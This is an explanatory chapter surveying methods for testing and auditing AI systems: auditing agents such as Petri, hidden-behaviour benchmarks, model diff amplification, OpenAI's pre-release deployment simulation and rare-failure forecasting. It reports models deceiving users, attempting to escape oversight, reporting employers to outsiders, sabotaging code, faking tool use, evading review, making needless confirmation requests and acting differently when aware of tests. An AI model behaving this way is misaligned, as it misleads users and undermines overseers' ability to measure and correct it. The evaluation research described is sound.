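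People still choose which topics to test. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes AdaTest++, an extended version of AdaTest that arranges topics in a tree of folders and suggests new ones. In the paper's example, a tester checking a sentiment classifier moves from "profession" to "sanitation work" and collects six sentences. The classifier fails on four because it treats sanitation jobs as negative. The tester can also mark an output "not sure", which AdaTest didn't allow. This option would suit an insurer's expert whose criteria are still changing.

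A model may still have bugs when a search stops finding them. Ribeiro and Lundberg had repaired a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing, adding data on six topics until new failures became hard to find. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) then used another tool, CoDev, on the same model and quickly found about five more kinds of bug in each topic. CoDev trains a small separate model on one topic and has a language model write examples on which the small and main models disagree, so it combines AdaTest's method with differential testing. The paper was promoting CoDev, but its result is a good reason to search with more than one tool.

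More recent work generates tests from a company's written rules. *AdaT²* (2026) tests customer-service agents with cases on either side of the boundaries in their policies. If an insurer requires customers to report a theft within 30 days, one test would have a customer report it on day 30 and another on day 31. The researchers evaluate the method on simulated airline, retail, telecom and banking agents, partly by planting faults in the policies and checking whether the tests detect them. They also check whether each generated test is valid, which is necessary because a language model can misread a rule when writing a test, just as it can when answering a customer.

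### Generated driving scenes

A driving system needs a test environment that reacts when the car brakes or turns. Replaying a recording isn't enough, because once the simulated car leaves the recorded route, its cameras should show things that nobody filmed. Software can rebuild a scene from recordings, but the images degrade if the new route differs too much from the recorded one. A Waymo spokeswoman told Transport Topics that such simulators are also "constrained by the on-road data they collect".

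Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis, announced a different kind of simulator in February. The Waymo World Model builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a very large collection of videos to generate interactive three-dimensional scenes. Waymo trained it further to produce the output of its cars' cameras and of their lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Engineers can control a simulation in three ways:

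- by changing what the Waymo car does, for example to see whether it could safely have kept going where it yielded;
- by changing the road layout, the traffic signals or the behaviour of other road users;
- by describing the time of day, the weather or a whole scene in words.

The simulator can also start from an ordinary dashcam video and generate what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded in the same scene. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, a truck facing the wrong way and an elephant on the road.

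Waymo's announcement gives no figures on how well the car's behaviour in simulated rare events predicts its behaviour in real ones. The company could test this for moderately rare events by recreating some that the fleet has recorded in the simulator and comparing the car's behaviour in both. It probably has few or no recordings of tornadoes, so for those it must assume that a simulator which is accurate on familiar scenes remains accurate on extreme ones. This assumption matters most when the simulated car drives well. If the car crashes, engineers can examine the scene and decide whether the cause was realistic, but if it passes the elephant safely, they may never notice that the lidar image was easier to interpret than a real elephant's would be.

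### Auditing one language model with another

A language model can simulate a customer, much as a world model simulates a street. Since 2025, AI developers have used such simulations to look for misbehaviour in new models before release. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an early version from July 2025, in which one agent held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and found seven of the ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models.

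Anthropic released *Petri*, an automated system for testing models, in October 2025. A person writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of a scenario to try. One model, the auditor, then plays the user and simulates the environment of the model under test, called the target, including the results of the target's tool calls. If a conversation is unproductive, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else. A third model, the judge, scores each finished transcript on 36 qualities, such as deception of the user, so that people can read the most worrying transcripts first.

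In Petri's first published trial, five auditors each ran 14 models through 111 scenarios, producing 555 transcripts per model. Petri found deception, attempts to escape oversight and cooperation with harmful requests. Some models, acting as agents inside fictional companies, also reported their employers to outsiders. A few did this over conduct that the documents explicitly described as harmless, such as releasing clean water into the ocean.

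Anthropic studied the reporting behaviour further in controlled experiments that changed one feature of the scenario at a time. Models reported more when they had more freedom to act and when the company's leaders were involved. Dramatic hints in the documents, such as a remark that a regulator mustn't find out, had a measurable effect on only two of the models. The researchers had thought the hints seemed important when they read transcripts from one of those two, so from reading alone they would have expected the effect to be more general than it was.

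*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool for studying one behaviour in depth. The user describes the behaviour, and Bloom works out what would count as an example, generates scenarios, runs them and scores the results. Version 3 of Petri includes Bloom, and Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Anthropic says the UK government's AI Security Institute relies on Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, Anthropic research blog, 2026) describes cases in which current models acting as agents sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabeled data and coached whistleblowers.

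### How often the findings hold up

Petri's judge can miss subtle problems and flag harmless behaviour, and Anthropic advises users to check a sample by hand. The 2025 release doesn't give the share of flagged transcripts that people confirmed. Judges also disagree. GPT-5, for example, scored OpenAI's own models as less misaligned than the other judges did.

To test Bloom, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 matched the human scores best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean the same ordering. The researchers had refined their instructions partly by studying that model's mistakes, which probably favoured it. They also instructed models to show ten odd behaviours, one at a time, and tested whether Bloom could distinguish each modified model from the unmodified one. It succeeded for every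 behaviour except self-promotion, which the unmodified model showed about as much in the transcripts.

An auditor that doesn't know what to look for does much worse. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. An investigating agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 could question a model and then name ten suspected behaviours. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right, but only 35.5% of runs succeeded. Giving the agent summaries of Petri transcripts lowered the rate slightly, to 30.9%, although it helped with some behaviours. The agent identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and in 17 without them. The most useful tool, which had another model write many varied prompts, raised the overall success rate to 58.0%, but most of that gain disappeared on the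 models that were hardest to audit.

An insurer's assistant normally hasn't been trained to conceal a behaviour, as these models were, so its failures may be easier to find. The insurer can measure this with the same kind of test, by giving a copy of the assistant a faulty rule, such as asking for the policyholder's confirmation whenever a policy is more than 20 years old, and counting how many audits find the fault.

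Test inputs also need to be realistic, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The word "curious" appeared 233 times as often in the Petri auditor's messages as in real users' messages. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) had a model criticise and revise each auditor message before sending it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target, this raised the audits' win rate for realism from 10% to 26%, but they were still easy to distinguish from real use.

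### Exaggerating the difference between two versions

All these searches struggle when even a well-chosen input produces the failure only once in thousands of runs. If the failure came from recent training, model diff amplification can make it more frequent. Goodfire researchers introduced the method in 2025 in *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*.

Before choosing each piece of text, a language model gives every candidate a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The method calculates these scores with the model from before training and with the model from after it, then extends the difference:

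logits_amplified = logits_after + α · (logits_after − logits_before)

The software picks the next piece of text using the amplified scores, adds it to the response and repeats the calculation. In terms of probabilities p, each candidate's chance becomes proportional to

p_after · (p_after / p_before)^α

so a candidate that training made more likely gains still more. Suppose there are two ways to continue a reply, and training raised the harmful one's probability from 0.01% to 1%. With α = 0.3 its probability becomes about 4%, and with α = 1 about 50%. Larger values magnify the change more, but eventually the text stops making sense.

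Goodfire tested the method on a milder version of the emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues had found. It trained a small model on medical advice of which 5% was bad, rather than on only flawed examples. This is closer to what a company might do by accident. When asked an unrelated question about a marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 runs. With amplification, it did so about once in 30. For a 95% chance of seeing such an answer, a tester would need about 30,000 ordinary runs but only about 90 amplified ones.

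The method can also give early warning of a failure that emerges during training. Before a round of training, another small model refused a request for a hurtful message in all of 50,000 runs. Afterwards, it complied about once in 100 runs. When only 5% of the training was complete, the model still refused in all 50,000 ordinary runs, but the amplified version complied once in 25 runs.

Both models had about one billion parameters, far fewer than the models in most commercial assistants. The method requires the logits of both versions, so it suits a company that fine-tunes an open model much better than one that rents a model through a supplier. It can't reveal a failure that training left unchanged, because there is then no difference between the two scores to amplify.

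A company that rents a model has to compare versions using their ordinary replies. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes agents that write their own prompts to search for differences between two models. A fixed set of prompts might miss rare differences. An insurer could use such an agent whenever its supplier offers a new version.

### What a search result says about real use

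Goodfire warns that its method detects behaviours but overestimates their frequency, because it is designed to make them more common. Researchers have used amplified models to estimate real rates, but this requires a further calculation. The other searches have a similar bias, because their designers choose or adjust the inputs to provoke failures. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) notes that a model's absolute scores depend on how many of the scenarios could provoke the behaviour, and that this number is largely arbitrary. Comparisons between models on the same scenarios are more informative.

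The background material given to an auditor can change a target's score even when the target stays the same. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to check whether coding agents cheat on impossible tasks, scoring cheating from 1 to 10. When they gave the auditor a real program's code to make its scenarios more realistic, the average score for one pair of auditor and target fell from 4.8 to 1.3. When they gave it records of the target's earlier behaviour on a related benchmark, the average for one pair rose from 1.7 to 6.1. A summary of the benchmark, without the records, produced most of this increase. Each average came from about 20 runs, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance.

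The insurer would have the same problem with generated bereavement messages. Suppose its assistant fails on 10% of messages that mention the death directly and 60% of those that only imply it. If 90% of the messages a language model generates are direct, the measured failure rate is 15%. If 90% are indirect, the rate is 55%. If 60% of customers' messages are indirect, the rate customers experience is 40%. The insurer can learn the real share of indirect messages only from real conversations.

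## Replaying past conversations through a new model before release

The insurer's recorded conversations can also serve as test inputs. In a replay, a developer cuts a conversation off after one of the customer's messages and has a new version of the system write the next reply. When its supplier offers a new model, the insurer can replay last month's conversations with it and count the replies that show each failure it has defined. The recorded messages already reflect how often bereaved relatives mention the death only indirectly, so the insurer doesn't have to guess, and customers don't see the test replies.

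Software companies have long sent copies of real traffic to a new version of a program, and Tesla's shadow mode did much the same with live driving. In 2013 Léon Bottou and colleagues used records from a search engine's advertising system to estimate what effects changes to that system would have had.

### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

OpenAI published its version of replay in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). It has five steps:

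1. Developers pick user messages at random from recent conversations and keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message.
2. The unreleased model writes one reply to each.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the developers' list.
4. The developers fix the instructions for a judge model for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that the judge flags is the forecast.
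5. After release, the same judges grade a sample of the model's real replies, and the developers compare the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover forbidden content, such as harassment, and the other nine mostly cover deceptive or unhelpful conduct, such as misstating what a tool returned. The researchers removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the results provide little evidence about either.

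Rates are per 100,000 replies. If the insurer's conversations average five replies and each failed conversation contains one bad reply, its 40 daily failures work out to a rate of 40. This is close to the rate of hateful content in GPT-5.4's real replies, which was 39.

Because the same judges grade the simulated and the real replies, a close match between their failure rates doesn't show that either rate is correct. A judge that misses half of all failures will do so in both sets, so a company still has to test its judges against human labels.

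The new model also continues conversations that an older model began, so the replay may include messages that a better model would never have prompted. For example, a widow may write "He can't confirm it, he's dead" because the older model asked for her husband's confirmation. OpenAI's researchers tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. The result could be different for an assistant whose first reply often decides how the conversation goes.

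### What the forecasts got right

The researchers compared the simulation with "challenging prompts", a set of real messages that had made earlier models misbehave, which OpenAI already used in its safety reports. The comparison covered nine categories of forbidden content across three model changes, giving 27 cases. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the challenging prompts in seven. Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

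Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts were ties, because the prompts produced no extremist content from any of the models and so couldn't indicate a rise or a fall. The simulation got all three right, but its forecasts were based on a handful of replies because the rates were around one per 100,000.

Forecast and real rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of category and model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

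The researchers could test the audit for new kinds of failure on only one real case. GPT-5.1 had developed a habit that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers later audited a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and concluded that the audit would have exposed the habit before the real release. This is encouraging, but the test covered a single, fairly common behaviour. GPT-5.4 provided no further test, because an audit of its real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour.

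A replay that stops after one reply also lacks the customer's reaction, which is the clue that people reading real conversations find most useful. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used reasoning models to find unknown failures from how users responded.

### Where the forecasts failed

The simplest forecast is that nothing will change. The researchers had predicted that their simulation would beat it for GPT-5.4, and it didn't. These are some of the best and worst forecasts, per 100,000 replies:

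| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

For a forecast p and K failures in N real replies, the score was

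−(K · log p + (N − K) · log(1 − p)) / N

where lower is better. The simulation scored better than the old rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse. The poor forecast for fabricated facts almost exactly cancelled the excellent one for lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21. A developer relying on it would have expected the habit to nearly disappear, when in fact it more than tripled.

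In eight of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the new rate more accurately than the old rate did. It did so in three of the nine steadier categories. This is a strength, since developers most need to know about large changes. But before release they have only the forecast and the old model's real rate, so they can't tell which categories will change. For GPT-5.4, the forecast differed from the old rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and in three of those (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking) it got the direction of the change wrong.

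One remedy is to replay the old model too. GPT-5.2's simulated harassment rate was 37.6, a third below its real rate of 56.0. Comparing the new model's simulated rate of 36.5 with 37.6 correctly suggests little change, whereas comparing it with 56.0 suggests a large drop. The direction results above also compare simulated rates with each other. Scaling up the new forecast by the same proportion would give about 54 for harassment, closer to the real 63.4, but this correction makes the forecast for sexual content worse.

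The team registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The first set didn't beat either the old rates or the challenging prompts by more than chance could explain. The second clearly beat the challenging prompts, but the researchers later found they had miscalculated the rates for those prompts. Correcting the mistake left a narrow advantage (p = 0.047), which they say shouldn't count as confirmation. They also found that they had recorded GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, an error that had favoured their own method.

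The researchers report all of this, but OpenAI's shorter summary and The Decoder's article *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* give the advantage on large changes and omit the failure to beat the old rates overall. No outside group can repeat the main comparison, because it depends on OpenAI's private conversations.

### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real service or because people send different messages after the release. Williams and colleagues separated these causes with a second replay, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own real conversations. If the simulation were perfect, this replay would give the real rate. Any gap must come from the simulated environment, while a gap between the two replays must come from the messages:

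real rate / forecast = (real rate / replay on new messages) × (replay on new messages / forecast)

Suppose the insurer forecasts 10 failures per 100,000 replies from old messages and then observes 30. A replay of the new messages gives 12. The change in messages accounts for a factor of 1.2 (12/10) and the environment for a factor of 2.5 (30/12), which multiply to give the threefold error. The two factors can also partly cancel, so a forecast may look accurate despite containing both errors.

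For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. The researchers estimate that with a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main fault was generating the replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT, and they have since changed this. This plausibly explains calculator hacking, which depends on a working browser tool, but confirming that the fix worked requires checking another forecast against real use.

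Changes in the messages are harder to fix. The GPT-5.2 conversations came from December and January, and the team measured GPT-5.4 from 12 to 26 March. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Updates to ChatGPT's instructions may have caused some of that variation. The researchers now think they should have used only the most recent conversations. Even those can't help with a new feature. If the insurer starts letting customers upload death certificates, for example, none of the old conversations will contain one.

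### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, causes measurement error whose size and direction are hard to know. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research, describes experiments in which removing the awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common and adding it made such behaviour rarer. However, *Models may behave worse when eval aware* describes Google's Gemini models sometimes taking unethical actions even though their reasoning clearly identified the scenario as simulated or fictional.

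Williams and colleagues measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test, and searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment. They also searched for metagaming, which OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario. A model that follows an instruction only because a monitor might catch it disobeying is metagaming, even if it doesn't think it is being tested.

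| | Real use | Replay | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The replay is far closer to real use on every measure. Traditional tests were easy to spot mostly because of their format, such as exam-style questions. Tool errors may explain the slightly lower figures for the replay. A reply in the online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that these errors make models suspicious, and that this happens more in real use than in a replay without simulated tools.

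The comparison somewhat favors replay. GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations, but a new model has to continue an older model's and might notice the difference in style. Tests built from real messages, like OpenAI's challenging prompts, also avoid most of the artificial cues. Igor Ivanov, an outside researcher, says he has even made purpose-built scheming tests that are indistinguishable from real use.

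A newer problem is that several of the judges read the model's reasoning and count a false claim as a fabrication only if the reasoning shows that the model knew it was untrue. If a new model stops writing down its doubts, its measured fabrication rate will fall even if it misleads users just as often. OpenAI reports in its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, that the model's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

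### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying a chat needs only text, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read and change files. Letting an unreleased model repeat them on live systems could cause the damage developers want to predict. The files have also usually changed since the original run. An insurer whose assistant can issue payments has the same problem.

OpenAI's researchers had a second language model invent the tools' responses, an idea from earlier work on testing agents. They tried this on about 120,000 recorded tasks in which OpenAI employees had used its coding agent, Codex, with GPT-5.4. The new model was GPT-5.5. The simulator could draw on four kinds of material:

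- the original run, so that an identical call got an identical result, including any temporary fault;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could actually run commands that needed no network;
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and responses;
- read-only access to network services.

To check realism, the researchers showed a judge model a real continuation and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this material and 49.5% when it had all four kinds, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had tuned both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, and a better judge might still find differences. A stronger check is whether failures occur equally often in simulated and real runs. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks with simulated tools, its rates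 of misbehaviour were close to the real ones, though OpenAI describes them as only "just about" within the margin of error.

The simulation is weakest when the new model does something the old one didn't. If the insurer's new assistant looks up a policy that the old one never opened, the simulator has no recorded answer to copy. If it invents a record without a date of death, it could create a failure that wouldn't happen in real use, or hide one that would.

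OpenAI has kept using the method. Its safety report for GPT-5.5 includes rates from replayed GPT-5.4 conversations and warns that both the traffic and the company's processing change over time. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks.

### Public conversations in place of private logs

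Researchers outside the AI companies have no such logs. The best-known substitute is WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants got free access to ChatGPT models in return for sharing their chats. OpenAI's researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models had the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

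Replaying public chat data through a new model is useful for spotting large differences between models, but not for deciding close cases. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested five OpenAI models and found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as misstating tool results. The public dataset WildChat is of little use for these categories because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

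Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. In this study, the average error across the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold without it, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 check the responses for any misaligned behaviour. For the 11 models with published results from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, the replay ranking nearly matched Petri's (a rank correlation of 0.97). Since Petri tests for rare, serious misconduct and WildChat is mostly everyday chat, the researchers suggest that both rankings may largely reflect general quality. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same order, but it was OpenAI's o3, so the comparison can't rule out that bias.

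WildChat would be little use to the insurer, because few people discuss their insurance claims in it. If the insurer is launching its first assistant, its staff's past chats with customers are a better substitute, although people may write differently to a machine.

### How rare a failure a replay can find

A replay can reveal only failures that occur in the sampled conversations. OpenAI reports that the rarest failures it could detect in its experiments occurred in about one in 200,000 messages. In a replay of 200,000 messages, a failure with that rate has a 37% chance of not appearing. If a failure appears once in such a replay, its true rate could still be more than five times that.

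A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million, which is 50 days of traffic for the insurer. Generating ten replies to each conversation would help find failures that occur at random on ordinary messages, but it wouldn't add new kinds of customers. To estimate the rate of failures too rare to show up in the replay, developers have to sample risky inputs more heavily and correct for it, or extrapolate from more common behaviour. A replay that finds no failures is therefore a reason to begin a staged release, in which a small share of customers get the new version first, but it doesn't justify releasing to everyone at once.

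## Estimating the rate of failures too rare to observe

Suppose the insurer's assistant tells one customer in a million that a claim has been paid when it hasn't. If the company tries to measure this rate with one million test runs, it has a 37% chance of seeing no failures and only a 55% chance of getting an estimate within a factor of two of the truth. With ten million runs, which produce ten failures on average, the chance of getting an estimate that close rises to 97%. Ten million conversations are 500 days of the insurer's traffic, and every new version of the assistant would need a new measurement.

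The grading would also have to be almost perfect. A judge model that wrongly flags one good reply in 100,000 would produce about 100 false positives along with the ten real failures.

AI companies mostly estimate failure rates by counting failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model tried to get around an automated review in 0.0% of samples. By the rule of three, observing no failures only puts an upper bound on the rate. To estimate the rate itself, developers need a quantity they can measure even when no run fails, such as the probability that the model assigns to a bad reply.

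### Rare inputs and improbable replies

If input x makes up a share D(x) of all inputs and has elicitation probability p(x), then

failure rate = Σ D(x) · p(x)

A rate of one in a million can therefore come from a rare message that always fails or from an everyday question that fails one time in a million. Some methods extrapolate from tested inputs to a larger number, and others estimate p(x) for one fixed input.

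### Forecasting from the worst test inputs

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small set of test inputs to forecast the highest probability that any single input in a much larger set would elicit a given behavior. In most of their experiments, they chose the exact wording of a harmful reply in advance. They then multiplied the model's probabilities for each token to get the probability of the whole reply, which let them measure very small values without sampling.

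They then convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

using natural logarithms. A higher probability gives a higher score. Let S(ψ) be the share of inputs that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that for many distributions log S(ψ) is close to a straight line when ψ is large:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. To find the score that one input in n exceeds, they set S(ψ) to 1/n and solve:

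ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

The score ψ converts back to a forecast probability of exp(−exp(−ψ)). Along this line, each tenfold increase in the number of inputs multiplies −log p by a constant factor.

Suppose the insurer tests 1,000 messages, and the fitted line gives a probability of one in a million for the worst message in 100 and one in 10,000 for the worst in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds, and the forecast continues at that pace:

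| Number of messages | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (fitted) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (fitted) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 (forecast) |

The company would almost certainly see no failure if it ran each of its 1,000 test messages once. Yet the forecast is that five days of traffic will include a message with about a 1-in-60 chance of causing a failure.

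Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, using requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

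For comparison, the researchers fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. The difference was larger when they forecast the share of inputs that would exceed a chosen elicitation probability. The line was off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude on average, and the normal distribution by three to four.

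They also checked less artificial measures. In one test, they sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions, rather than relying on one exact sentence. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. In another test, they wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and forecast how likely the worst set was to make the model choose a power-seeking or similarly misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question. These forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points.

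These results cover extrapolations of up to three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test messages to the insurer's 7.3 million conversations a year would require nearly four. The method also assumes that future inputs come from the same mix as the test inputs. Because it uses only ten scores, another random test set can give quite a different forecast.

### When the forecast is too low

In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) worked out where the forecast errors come from. They compare the forecast with the highest score that actually occurs and divide the difference into four terms:

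forecast − actual = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder

The rank term comes from fitting a line to a few of the highest scores. It is positive on average for nearly any number of points and length of extrapolation a developer would choose, so a typical forecast is too high, and therefore cautious. Jones and colleagues likewise found that their forecasts were more often too high than too low. The curvature term is positive if high scores become rare faster than the line predicts, and negative if they become rare more slowly.

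The occupancy term matters when the test set contains no examples of a rare group on which the model does badly. Suppose such a group makes up 0.03% of the insurer's messages. A test set of 1,000 has a 74% chance of containing none of them, but 10,000 messages in real use have a 95% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, the ten highest test scores all come from ordinary messages, and the line fitted to them may be far too low. The company therefore can't rely on the bias towards caution in the situation where it most needs it.

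The insurer can reduce the problem by sampling test messages from each slice it knows about and forecasting each slice separately. This doesn't help with a slice nobody has thought of. Schwarzer and Niekum also examined several scores on real chatbot conversations, including reply length and toxicity, and found that the shape of the upper tail varied greatly with the score and the size of the test set. A developer therefore can't apply one standard correction to every forecast.

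One proposal is to train the model itself so that its failures become easier to forecast. Since the forecast error depends smoothly on the model's weights, training can reduce it directly. A simple version often made the model more predictable by making it riskier, so a revised version blocks any change that would raise an input's risk score. The revised version reduced forecast errors in two small proof-of-concept experiments, one with a language model guarding a password and one with a program moving through a grid of hazards.

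### Importance sampling

To forecast from its worst test messages, the insurer needs each message's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a reply to it contains the false statement. It can't calculate this from the probability of one fixed sentence if the assistant can express the same false statement in hundreds of ways. Sampling 100 replies to each message won't distinguish a probability of one in 10,000 from one in a million either, because in both cases the sample will usually contain no failures.

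Importance sampling generates replies from a different model, called the proposal, that fails more often, and then corrects for the difference. If p(x) is the original model's probability of reply x, q(x) the proposal's probability of it, and h(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k replies is

(1/k) · Σ h(x_i) · p(x_i) / q(x_i)

Suppose the original model gives a particular false reply with probability one in a million and the proposal gives it half the time. Each false reply from the proposal has a weight of 0.000001 / 0.5 = 0.000002. A hundred runs of the proposal produce about 50 false replies, whose weights add up to about 0.0001. Dividing by the number of runs gives the correct rate of one in a million. Measuring that rate by counting false replies from the original model would take about ten million runs.

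The estimate is unbiased (its average over many repetitions is correct) as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the original model can. A single estimate can still be badly wrong. Suppose the false reply has two forms. The original model gives form A with probability 0.4 in a million and form B with probability 0.6 in a million, while the proposal gives A half the time but B only once in 100,000 runs. A hundred runs have a 99.9% chance of containing no B. The estimate is then about 0.4 in a million, which is too low by a factor of 2.5, and the runs show no sign of a problem. In the remaining 0.1% of cases, a single B has such a large weight that the estimate is about 600 times too high, which brings the average up to the correct value.

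Long replies make this worse, because a reply's weight is the product of the ratios for all its pieces. If the two models differ by 5% in the same direction on each of 300 pieces, the weight changes by a factor of about two million. Much of the research therefore goes into finding a proposal that fails often but otherwise stays close to the original model.

### Reweighting inputs in very small models

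*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) applied importance sampling to inputs. Wu and Hilton estimated how often a random input would produce a chosen output in models with one, two and four layers that always output the most probable next piece of text. The inputs were strings of random words or fragments of code, generated according to eight recipes. To learn the true rates, the researchers ran about 4.3 billion inputs per recipe through each model, then chose outputs with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

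Two of the methods searched for inputs that made the chosen output more likely, then reweighted the results. Two others recorded the model's internal activity or output scores on ordinary inputs, fitted a distribution and extrapolated from it, without searching for failing inputs. The better of these two, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each record of internal activity into two parts and combines parts from different inputs, so that n inputs give n² artificial examples. It assumes that the two parts are independent.

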